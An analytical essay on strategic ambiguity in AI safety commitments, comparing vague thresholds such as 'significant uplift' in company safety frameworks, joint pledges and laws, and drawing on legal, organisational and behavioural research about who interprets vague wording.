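# Strategic ambiguity in AI safety commitments and regulatory texts

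## What strategic ambiguity is and where it appears in AI rules

Strategic ambiguity is wording that drafters deliberately leave open so that parties with different positions can all accept it. Diplomats and legislators have long used it. It also appears in the texts that govern the most capable AI models: companies' published safety policies, their joint pledges, and laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

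One example is "significant uplift", from the thresholds that AI companies have set for biological weapons risk. Uplift is the help that a model gives someone beyond what they could manage with other resources. If a model would give attackers significant uplift, the company has promised closer scrutiny, stronger safeguards or both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the wording of six companies, all members of this industry body. According to the Forum, all thresholds describe the uplift as "significant," "meaningful" or "material", and developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much of it calls for action. (Meta's entries in the appendix lack these words, though Meta's own "sufficient" capabilities is hardly a firmer test.)

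A company, a sceptic and a regulator could all accept that phrase and still disagree about every model they looked at.

A company might read "significantly help" to mean help that changes the particular threat it has in mind. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when its policy had an upper threshold for models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic conceded that "at face value" many models already gave such help. It called this "a very literal reading" that missed the risks the policy was about, and it expected to revise the wording, which it did in May. In the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the test is whether a model can "functionally substitute for" scarce human specialists.

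Sceptics of the risk can read "significant" as requiring a measured effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines "material" uplift as "statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude". Its trial at Amazon covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The paper also cites an earlier RAND trial, with 15 teams and models from 2023, that found no significant difference in the viability of biological attack plans. Sceptics can comfortably accept the word "significant" on this reading, because a trial of 15 teams would miss anything but a large effect.

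A regulator is held responsible if an attack happens, so it could count any help that makes a mass-casualty event noticeably more likely, whether or not a trial has detected it.

Companies can also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research or tools, a baseline that rises as public tools improve. The same model could therefore pass one company's test and fail the other's.

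Companies have not always read the phrase in their own favour. Anthropic has provisionally treated models since Claude Opus 4 as over its lower threshold, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as over its "High" threshold without "definitive evidence" that it was, but each company made that decision itself.

### Kinds of open wording

The word "significant" is vague, and vagueness is only one of several ways to leave a text open to interpretation. People often call all of them ambiguity, but they work differently and need different fixes.

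- Ambiguity in the narrow sense means that a text has two or more distinct readings. In February 2026 Anthropic set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". As Anthropic later acknowledged, this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers.
- Vagueness means that a word has one meaning and no sharp boundary, as with "significantly help".
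- Discretionary language leaves the promised act to the promiser's choice. xAI's framework sets out thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records.
- Deferred specification is a promise to define something later. Anthropic once wrote that its threshold and safeguards for cyberattacks were "not clear at present"; Anterola and colleagues point out that it then dropped the category without settling either.
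- A relative threshold moves with what competitors do. If Anthropic is ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a "significant lead".
- Plain silence is the absence of any provision. Of the twelve company policies that METR, an AI evaluation group, compared in December 2025, four had no conditions for halting development and three had none for halting deployment.

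A drafter can fix a phrase that has two meanings by choosing one, as Anthropic did here within six weeks. Vagueness is harder to fix, though a number or a set of worked examples will narrow it. Precision does little for discretionary language. xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most companies, but an exact figure still commits it to very little when the policy says only that it "may" act. Silence is the easiest to miss, because readers usually notice it only when they compare policies.

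### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content is fixed in advance, and standards, whose content is decided later by whoever applies them. For example, the EU AI Act uses a rule when it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations, while "reasonable care" is a standard.

Many texts mix rules and standards, sometimes within a sentence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The figures are rule-like, but "materially contribute" is a standard, so the definition specifies how large the harm must be but not how much of it the model must have caused. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model unless the remaining risk falls within "acceptable levels", which is another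 standard.

The advantage of a rule is that people can see when someone breaks it. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days past the three-month interval in its policy. If the policy had required testing "regularly", there would have been no breach to report. The episode also shows a drawback of rules, because Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

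Thresholds involve a similar trade-off. The Frontier Model Forum considers computing power fairly easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger, and capability a better guide but harder to measure. Most companies have based their thresholds on capability and described them in words rather than numbers. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility across different models and contexts". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that aviation and nuclear power, unlike AI companies, use explicit quantitative risk thresholds in their risk management.

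How strict a standard is depends on who has the authority to interpret it. At Anthropic this is largely one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside researchers examined one of these decisions, on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. They agreed with Anthropic that it probably had not. But they criticized the company's process, because the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of this risk.

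### Why open wording is not always strategic

Some open wording reflects honest uncertainty. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its experience with biology gives some reason to believe this. When it introduced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) called biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models arrive before such trials end. This is the company's own account, but the mixed results of the uplift trials also support it.

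Other ambiguous wording is just bad drafting. The sentence about compressing two years of progress into one looks like a slip, since Anthropic corrected it after readers noticed it.

Even when a drafter leaves a gap deliberately, the motive can be unclear. Anthropic says that it "intentionally" left the higher tiers of safeguards in its original policy "largely undefined", hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would apply to. The statement establishes that the gap was deliberate, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether Anthropic wanted to wait for information, to keep the support of people with different positions, or both.

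LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, avoid the difficulty by not requiring conscious intent to deceive. They study words such as "alignment", which have a narrow technical sense and a richer everyday one. In their account, using such a word can be strategic even if the speaker is sincere, provided the effects are foreseeable and institutions reward its use. This is a reasonable way to study hype, but it would be too broad for commitments. Nearly every open-ended term is foreseeably convenient for somebody, so honest uncertainty would count as strategy.

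If purpose stays in the definition, someone has to produce evidence of it, and three kinds of evidence help:

- Drafting records are usually the strongest, since they can show one party proposing a figure and another refusing it.
- Deleted specifics show that a more precise version was available, which makes "we did not know how to say it" a weaker explanation.
- Statements by negotiators can supply the reason itself, although the people who make them often have a stake in how the deal looks.

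Anthropic's policy has become less specific in some places. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, Anthropic measured a model's help to amateurs against "2023-level online resources" and assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year. The corresponding threshold in the July 2026 edition keeps the word "significantly" but omits this baseline. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a larger change of this sort, in which measures that Anthropic had presented as its own commitments became recommendations to the whole industry. But the threshold for novel weapons became more specific in May 2026, which counts against a steady drift towards looseness. A deletion alone also does not reveal a motive, since a drafter may drop a figure because it was inconvenient or because it was wrong.

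The final text reveals even less, because different motives can produce the same words. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text, reproduced in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, uses "as appropriate" four times. The signatories explain that their approaches may change given "the evolving state of the science". Drafters would write "as appropriate" whether they sincerely believed that or needed to keep a reluctant company in the negotiations.

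### Three families of text

Open wording has different consequences depending on who gets to read it, and that varies between company safety frameworks, joint pledges and laws.

| Family | Who writes it | Who interprets it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company | The company's own officers | The company's leadership and board, unless a law gives someone else the power |
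| Joint pledges | Companies and the governments that invite them | Each signatory | Nobody with legal power |
| Laws | Legislators, with regulators and standards bodies adding detail | Companies at first, then regulators and finally courts | Regulators, public prosecutors and courts |

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Twelve companies had one by December 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability for these voluntary commitments as "failing" because companies report on themselves and revise the commitments unilaterally. This is a little too harsh on Anthropic, which now commissions a third-party review about once a year. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside review has so far mostly covered the policy's rules,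 such as whether a risk report came out on time. The reviewer has no mandate to apply standards, such as whether the risk in the report was acceptable.

In the Seoul pledge, each company promised to set its own thresholds for "intolerable" risk. Companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company can keep this promise by explaining that they do not. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds later, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) criticises an earlier set of pledges, which companies made to the White House from July 2023, as ambiguous. It finds that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, these pledges give the public no way to verify what a company did.

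Laws also contain terms that are open to interpretation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives "strictly necessary" and "to the extent to which" as examples from the AI Act. Unlike with a safety commitment, someone other than the party bound by the law can eventually impose an interpretation.

The families also overlap. SB 53 makes companies liable for breaking their own published frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for "measurable" risk tiers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for use under both regimes. Its middle tier for biological and chemical threats is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".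 A regulator or court may therefore have to interpret an adverb or adjective that a company first chose for its own use.

### Three possible effects

Open wording can bring in parties who would have refused to sign a precise text, and they may get a working arrangement out of it. The Seoul signatories included American, European, Korean, Emirati and Chinese companies, which is consistent with this, but their signatures don't show that a more precise text would have lost any of them.

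Strategic ambiguity can also let parties sign a text and defer their disagreement until someone has to apply the ambiguous term to a case. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes the AI Act in roughly this way, as a law whose abstract requirements leave room for different communities to negotiate and contest their meaning.

Strategic ambiguity can also remove accountability if the wording is so open that no conduct would count as a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises a milder version of this concern, finding that the published frameworks are better suited to internal experiment than to external accountability.

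A single phrase may have all of these effects, one after another. Whether agreement leads to conflict or to lost accountability probably depends a good deal on who interprets the phrase. The parties will eventually have to contest its meaning if a regulator or court can impose a reading, but they may never have to if the company that made the promise also decides what it means.

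## Theories of why negotiators write vaguely and when it should work

Nobody can rely on a commitment without knowing what it requires. Researchers who study organisations, law and courts have offered several explanations of why people write vague ones anyway. The main explanations predate today's AI policy, and they differ on who benefits and on who is assumed to interpret the text. Those assumptions about interpreters matter a lot when someone applies the explanations to AI companies.

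### Keeping an organisation together

In the early 1980s most teachers and researchers of organisational communication encouraged clarity. Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity is neither normal in organisations nor a sensible measure of how well they work. He reasoned that communicators have "multiple, often conflicting goals" and try to satisfy all of them tolerably well instead of achieving one fully (quoted in *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication*). For example, a manager may want to set a direction without alienating half of the staff, and a vague message can do both.

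Eisenberg argued that strategic ambiguity serves three functions. It promotes "unified diversity", in which people commit to a shared goal but each interpret it to suit their own work. It makes change easier, because an organisation can reinterpret a broad goal without repealing it. It also preserves "privileged positions" by amplifying what people already think of the speaker. They fill the gaps in a vague message with those beliefs, so a trusted manager gets the benefit of the doubt. A vague speaker can also later deny having meant whatever turned out badly.

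The word "significant" in a company's safety policy could have all of these effects. Researchers who fear a catastrophe and product managers who don't can both work under the policy. The company can change its tests without changing the policy, and people who already trust the company will assume that it interprets "significant" strictly.

If Eisenberg is right, a vague goal should hold a mixed group together longer than a precise one would, but it should also protect whoever is already in charge. Anyone who cites him in favour of vague safety commitments has to accept both effects, because the same wording produces them.

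One objection is that subordinates often aren't free to choose their own reading. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises a workplace study in which employees interpreted an ambiguous message the way their managers told them to, rather than coming up with many interpretations. They knew the ambiguity caused problems but convinced themselves that this was natural. One study can't show how common this pattern is, but it seems relevant to company safety frameworks, because an employee who disagrees about what "significant" means works for the people who decide its meaning.

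Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe a wider split in the research. Some writers see ambiguity as an obstacle to collective action, because people with different and often unstated aims struggle to agree. Others see it as a resource for such people. Both views could be right, since ambiguity may help parties sign a text but make it harder to act on later.

### The cost of deciding in advance

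Eisenberg's argument would hold even if precise wording cost nothing to produce. In practice it can be expensive, and *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses when the expense is worthwhile. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards only by whether the law's content is set before or after people act, so either can be simple or complex. The common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct usually comes from comparing a simple rule with a complex standard.

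A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to investigate the question and settle it in advance. But a standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what a court will decide, often with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to investigate each case that reaches it. Rules therefore suit common situations, since lawmakers do the work once and everybody else saves effort each time. Standards suit rare and varied situations, where lawmakers writing rules would spend time on questions that might never arise. Rules may also improve behaviour, because people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is.

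The implications for AI depend on the text. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and each generation raises new problems, so a standard such as "acceptable risk" looks economical for them. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, apply to far more firms, many without specialist staff. Kaplow's reasoning favours defining an "appropriate" level of accuracy once for all these firms instead of having each work it out separately, which is roughly the job of the EU's harmonised standards.

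Even for the most capable models, the case for standards gets weaker over time, because each company has to ask the same question about biological weapons for every major model it builds, and the work of answering it from scratch adds up. But a rule loses much of its advantage if lawmakers have to rewrite it every year.

Kaplow adds up costs for society as a whole and assumes that everyone knows them. Negotiators care about their own share of the costs and often have private information. An AI company knows far better than a legislature what a safeguard would cost it, so under a standard of "reasonable" care it can exaggerate the cost to justify doing less. A rule leaves less room for this once it is in force, but the company can still exaggerate the cost while lawmakers are drafting the rule.

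Legal uncertainty also doesn't hurt everyone whom a law binds. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, modelled its effects on risk-neutral agents, meaning people or firms that care only about the average outcome. They found that:

- more uncertainty about the law or the facts makes these agents worse off if larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement, or lead to larger penalties;
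- more uncertainty about the chance of detection or the size of the penalty makes no difference to them;
- more uncertainty about the law makes them better off if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans.

Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) gives a company that asks the US securities regulator for a no-action letter as an example of the case where uncertainty helps. Companies often complain that vague rules are a burden, and on this model the complaint is more believable under some enforcement systems than others. A purely voluntary framework doesn't fit any of these cases well. If nobody outside the company can penalise it or withhold approval, vagueness does it little harm, except perhaps to its reputation.

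### Orders that officials might ignore

Courts have a different reason to write vaguely. They depend on other parts of government to carry out their rulings, and earlier research had shown that officials are less likely to implement vague opinions than clear ones. This makes judges' use of vague language puzzling.

*The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why judges write vague rulings. A judge who is unsure which policy will work can leave the details to officials who know more, much as a legislature gives discretion to an agency. A judge who expects officials to disobey can also use vagueness to keep their defiance out of public view, since it is hard to show that anyone has broken a vague order. But the judge then loses a source of pressure, because officials may fear the public's reaction if they openly defy a clear ruling.

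This suggests that judges should write clearly when the public would notice and punish defiance. They should write vaguely when they trust the officials' expertise or expect defiance they cannot stop.

A government that invites AI companies to sign a voluntary pledge is in a similar position, because it has no legal power to enforce it. Suppose the UK government had persuaded the Seoul signatories to accept a numerical risk limit and one of them had then openly exceeded it. The breach would have embarrassed the company, but it would also have shown how little the government could do about it. Vague wording such as "as appropriate" protects both the company and the government from this.

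Readers can't use the theory to infer a government's motive from the text, because governments write vaguely both when they trust companies and when they expect defiance. Using vague wording to hide defiance benefits the court or government but not the people the order was meant to protect. Judges can also write opinions without the agreement of the officials who must obey them, whereas companies can refuse to sign a pledge.

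Drafters also don't need vague words to delegate. A clause such as "the regulator shall set the threshold by June" leaves the threshold open but specifies who decides. Drafters who only want to use someone else's expertise could write a clause like this. If they instead use a vague adjective and name nobody to interpret it, a lack of information is at best part of the explanation.

### Agreeing on the act without agreeing on the reasons

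Negotiators who disagree on principles can sometimes reach a precise agreement by leaving the principles out. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that participants in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they try to agree on something more specific. For example, people who disagree about whether nature has value in itself can still agree to protect a certain wetland. Sunstein considered such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different values to show each other respect.

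Strategic ambiguity leaves open what the parties have agreed to do, whereas an incompletely theorised agreement specifies the act precisely and omits only the reasons for it. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases people sign the same text while disagreeing.

One way to tell an incompletely theorised agreement from an agreement on wording alone is to describe a specific case to each party and ask whether the conduct would comply. The agreement is incompletely theorised if the parties give the same answer, even for different reasons. If they give different answers about the same facts, they have agreed only on the words.

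A group that worries about pandemics and a company that wants protection from lawsuits could both sign a pledge not to release a model until a named outside laboratory has tested it for biological risks. They would agree about whether any given release broke the pledge. They could also both sign a promise of "appropriate testing before release", but would probably argue about the first model that the company tested only in-house.

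The term "incompletely theorized agreement" is a little confusing because Sunstein also uses it more broadly. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) applies it to agreements on abstract formulations such as "freedom of speech", as well as to agreements on particular doctrines and practices. An agreement on an abstraction is much more like strategic ambiguity, since people who all support free speech may disagree about nearly every hard case. The narrower meaning, agreement on what to do without agreement on why, is more useful for AI commitments.

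Leaving the reasons for an agreement unstated can be valuable even when the promised act is precise. Woods (2018) argues in *The Transparency Tax* that too much transparency makes it harder for people to support a law while telling a self-serving story about it. For example, an AI company might tell investors that it accepted outside testing to win customers, and tell its researchers that it did so to prevent a disaster. If the agreement required every signatory to endorse a single official reason, some might leave.

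However, leaving the reasons unstated can cause trouble when circumstances change. The AI Act's computing threshold is precise, but people can accept it for different reasons. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, regulators will have to decide whether to revise the threshold. People who accepted it because they feared the models would probably want to lower it, while those who mainly wanted to exempt small firms might want to leave it alone. Incompletely theorised agreements therefore work best while the relationship between a rule and its various purposes stays the same, which is hard to expect in AI.

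### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's if-then commitments are probably the clearest attempt at an agreement of this kind in AI safety. He helped develop the idea with METR in 2023 and described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The basic form is that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or development if they aren't ready.

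Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "if", which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

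People can sign such a commitment without agreeing on whether the risks are near, because they need to agree only on what should happen if the capability arrives. Those who expect it soon will expect the commitment to produce important safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away, or will never arrive, will expect to do little more than run some tests.

This works best if both groups would recognise the situation when it arrived. If the condition is vague, their disagreement about timing can return as a disagreement about whether a model has crossed the tripwire. The worried group will say that the model gives attackers a "substantial" chance, the sceptics will say that the chance is real but not substantial, and neither group will have to admit that it was wrong about the future.

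In his notes, Karnofsky defines the "if" more narrowly. The malicious person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the subject. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. He leaves the meaning of "catastrophic" open, though he mentions Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. Two signatories would therefore agree about a model that could help a novice cause a pandemic on that scale, but they could easily disagree about one that could help with an attack that kills 500 people.

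The "if" is even vaguer in practice because it is hard to measure. To test the tripwire directly, researchers would have to give novices a model and see whether they could make and release a real weapon, which nobody will do. Developers can use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, but these are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 were much simpler and only checked, for instance, whether the model could answer biology questions. Because these tests are easier than the real task, even a precisely written "if" becomes hard to apply once models start to pass them, as Anthropic found in biology.

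Karnofsky proposes a buffer that makes the safeguards mandatory when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. This is sensible because an error at the earlier line is less likely to be catastrophic. It doesn't remove the vagueness, since people can also argue about what counts as "near".

The "then" in an if-then commitment can also be vague. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind had listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but had left itself free to decide case by case which safeguards to apply to each capability. Under such a commitment, everyone could agree that a model had crossed the threshold and still disagree about what the company had to do. Karnofsky also allows for an escape clause that would release a company if a competitor outside the agreement was "close to" building more capable models, and someone would have to decide what "close to" means.

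A vague "if" takes away much of the benefit. The commitment still gets companies to run tests and plan their safeguards, and it still covers the clear cases. But the parties can no longer be sure that events will settle their disagreement. This happened to some extent when Anthropic rejected the literal reading of its weapons threshold in spring 2026 and then rewrote the threshold. A sceptic and a worried observer who had both relied on the old wording would have had no say in either decision.

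### When a vague text is worth signing

A simple calculation helps to show what is at stake. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any real negotiation.

Two sides are negotiating over a promise that one of them, the bound party, will have to keep. An agreement that works as intended is worth 100 to each side, and no agreement is worth 0. If the other side insists on precise wording, the talks have a 40% chance of collapsing, so the expected value of insisting is 0.6 × 100 = 60.

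Both sides would certainly sign a vague text, but there is a 50% chance of a later dispute, in which each would lose 30. If a neutral body interprets the text, signing is worth 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 85, well above 60. If the bound party interprets the text, it will choose the reading that suits it, and the other side will lose a further 60 in a dispute. Signing is then worth 100 − 0.5 × (30 + 60) = 55 to the other side.

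| | Insist on precise text | Vague text, neutral interpreter | Vague text, bound party interprets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of signing | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected loss from disputes | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Value to the other side | 60 | 85 | 55 |

The same wording is therefore a good deal or a bad one for the other side depending on who interprets it.

In general, a side does better with the vague text when

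p(D + L) < qV

where:

- V is the value of a working agreement to that side;
- q is the probability that insisting on precision makes the talks collapse;
- p is the probability of a later dispute over the vague text;
- D is what a dispute costs that side, whoever wins;
- L is the further loss to that side in a dispute if the other party controls the interpretation. With a neutral interpreter, L is zero.

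The left side of the inequality is the expected loss from vagueness, and the right side is the expected loss from insisting on precision. In the example, insisting has an expected loss of 40, while vagueness has an expected loss of 15 with a neutral interpreter and 45 without one. The better choice changes when L reaches 50.

This simplified example assumes that precise texts never lead to disputes, that a dispute doesn't destroy the agreement, and that each side cares only about the average result. A precise text can also set the wrong rule, as Kaplow's analysis would suggest for a technology that changes quickly, and this would make insisting on precision less valuable. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. But the condition separates two questions that people often treat as one, whether vagueness makes a deal more likely and whether the deal is still worth having.

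It also shows why the bound party's warnings deserve some suspicion. If the bound party gained the whole 60 that the other side loses, the vague text would be worth 100 + 0.5 × (60 − 30) = 115 to it, more than the 100 it would get from a precise text that everyone was certain to sign. It would then prefer vagueness even with no risk of collapse, and would have a reason to exaggerate q by threatening to walk out.

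The other side might still sign at 55, for several reasons:

- The bound party may have refused precise wording outright. Then q is 1, insisting is worth nothing, and 55 is clearly better.
- The other side may want to avoid the worst case. Insisting on precision leaves it with nothing 40% of the time. With the vague text, its worst result is 100 − 30 − 60 = 10. A cautious negotiator could reasonably accept a slightly lower average for that.
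- The people who sign may not be the ones who bear the loss. A minister who hosts a summit gets credit for a long list of signatures straight away, while any dispute may fall to a successor.
- It may expect the interpreter to change. Karnofsky's example timeline starts with voluntary commitments, moves on to outside audits and formal standards after a year or two, and then to regulation. Someone who believed in that timeline could accept the company's own reading for a while, since L would fall once an outsider took over.

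The other side would often do better to accept the vague wording and negotiate over who interprets it. With these numbers, a neutral interpreter raises the value of the text from 55 to 85, so demanding one is worthwhile unless the demand has more than about a 35% chance of ending the talks. A bound party that expects to gain from its own interpretation will resist this too.

### Four predictions

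The example treats a dispute as a single event with a fixed cost. In reality the loss often grows for as long as the question stays open, especially if the bound party can carry on as before in the meantime. This leads to four predictions, which evidence from contracts, treaties and AI policy could support or contradict:

1. Open wording should work better if someone other than the bound party interprets it. If companies that interpret their own commitments accept costly readings as often as outside interpreters impose them, this prediction is wrong, and L is smaller than critics assume.
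2. Open wording should do less harm if the parties set a date for settling its meaning and name a body to do it. A date alone may achieve little, so the useful comparison is between deadlines that have consequences and deadlines that parties can miss freely.
3. The provisions that apply until then should affect how quickly the parties settle. If a company may not deploy a model until someone has defined "acceptable risk", it will want a definition soon. If it can deploy freely in the meantime, it can afford to wait.
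4. Vague terms should stay vague for longer when the bound party gains from delay. Delay may let it keep selling a product, avoid the cost of a safeguard or wait for a friendlier government. If such parties push for early clarity just as often as parties that lose from delay, honest uncertainty becomes a more plausible explanation for the vagueness.

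## Experiments, contracts and treaties outside AI

AI safety policies are too few and too recent to test these four predictions fairly, and nobody can give half the companies a vague threshold and the other half a precise one. People have worked under vague wording for much longer in other fields. Experiments can isolate its effect on individuals, but only in artificial settings. Contracts, employment law and treaties involve large organisations and high stakes, but the effect of vagueness there is hard to separate from other influences.

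### What people do with an excuse

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, paid 1,620 American online workers to play a game in which they moved a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. Each player started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second until they finished. Players were told to wait until the light turned green, but they knew that nobody would punish them for leaving early. The light turned green after 12 seconds, when a player who had waited had 8 points left.

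In one version the light went straight from red to green, and 58% of those who played without seeing anyone else's choice waited for green. In another version it turned yellow after 9 seconds, and only 39% waited. The share who ran the red light did not change, so the drop came entirely from people who would leave on yellow but not on red. These players had already given up about 35 pence by waiting at the red light, and then broke the rule to save the last 15. They seem to have wanted to follow the rule, or at least to feel that they were following it, until they had a decent excuse not to.

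Ambiguity also made onlookers more lenient. Another 1,606 participants rated possible moves from 1 (very socially inappropriate) to 4 (very socially appropriate). On average, they rated leaving after 9 seconds at 1.81 if the light was still red and 2.49 if it had turned yellow. This matters for voluntary commitments because disapproval is often the only penalty for breaking one.

However, the experiment did not test vague wording. The rule was precise, and a yellow light plainly isn't green. The ambiguity came from the situation. Molleman and colleagues leave ambiguously stated rules to future research. The players were also competing for pennies, and leaving early hurt nobody.

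*Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found that people complied about equally with legal rules and standards when they had no information about social norms. Compliance with the two differed once people had that information, and a norm of non-compliance had a much greater effect than a norm of compliance. A second study found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest. Vagueness may therefore do little harm by itself and matter mainly when people have some other reason to disobey. AI companies usually have such a reason, since safeguards cost money and can delay products.

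Bad examples also had more influence than good ones in the traffic-light game. With no yellow light, compliance fell from 58% to 39% among players who saw someone else leave after 9 seconds, but rose only to 64% among those who saw someone wait for green. If companies react in the same way, one signatory's loose reading of a joint pledge could reduce compliance more than another's strict reading increases it.

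Outside interpreters can be influenced too. *Anchoring Legal Standards*, by Feldman, Schurr and Teichman, tested the effect of anchors, which are reference points, usually numbers, that people see before making a judgement. Anchors shifted how participants interpreted vague legal standards in several areas of law, and they affected experienced lawyers as well as students. A company that puts the first number on "severe" harm may therefore influence a regulator, even if the regulator never formally accepts that number.

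Some evidence also favours vagueness. Feldman and Smith (2013), in *Behavioral Equity*, reviewed the behavioural research and concluded that ambiguity tends to reduce compliance but can lead people to do better than the law requires. In one experiment they describe, by Falk and Kosfeld, a player acting as an employer could either set a minimum output for a player acting as a worker or leave the amount to them. Workers produced less when there was a minimum, and said afterwards that they had seen it as a sign of distrust. A company that takes safety seriously might likewise respond to a detailed rule by doing only what it demands. But Feldman and Smith favour narrower rules where evasion would do more harm than exceeding the requirements would do good, as in much of tax law. Catastrophic risks seem to fit that description.

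Vague limits can also be harder to game. *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty* (Feldman and Lifshitz, 2011) surveyed a representative panel of Israelis about their employment practices, where the law offered benefits to people who did not count as employers. Respondents reported that the benefits would influence them less if they were unsure of getting them. They still expected uncertain benefits to influence other people, so they may have understated the influence on themselves. An AI developer could deliberately train a model just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but would find it much harder to aim just below a vague limit such as "systemic risk".

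The experiments are mainly relevant to the first prediction, about who interprets the text. People who apply a rule to themselves often choose the convenient reading when they benefit from it. Unlike individuals, companies have lawyers and review boards, who might reject convenient readings or find better arguments for them. 39% of players waited for green even with a yellow light and no penalty, so it isn't very surprising that Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes read their own thresholds strictly.

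### Why merger contracts stay vague

Large companies often choose vague terms even when they can easily afford to draft precise ones. Most agreements to buy a large company let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the deal closes. After the attacks of September 2001, and again after the 2008 financial crisis, lawyers predicted that drafters would replace this phrase with figures, such as a specified fall in earnings. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, found few signs that they had.

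Pfizer's contract to buy Wyeth, another drug maker, shows that the drafters could set numerical limits. It barred Wyeth from buying stakes in other businesses for more than $50 million each or $200 million altogether before the deal closed. But it described a material adverse change as one "materially adverse" to Wyeth's finances or business, and gave no figure.

Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of litigation can make a vague clause work better than a numerical test. A share price, for example, costs little to prove but is unreliable, because it can fall with the whole market or hold up while the business deteriorates. Under a vague clause, a seller who wants to hold a reluctant buyer to the deal has to pay for a lawsuit. The seller usually knows whether the business is still sound, and will be more willing to sue if it is, because the court is then more likely to rule in the seller's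 favour.

A simplified version shows when this works. Suppose that the seller has an amount S at stake, that suing costs c, and that the court decides correctly with probability a. A seller whose business is sound can expect to win aS, while one whose business has collapsed can expect only (1 − a)S. Only the seller with the sound business will sue if

(1 − a)S < c < aS

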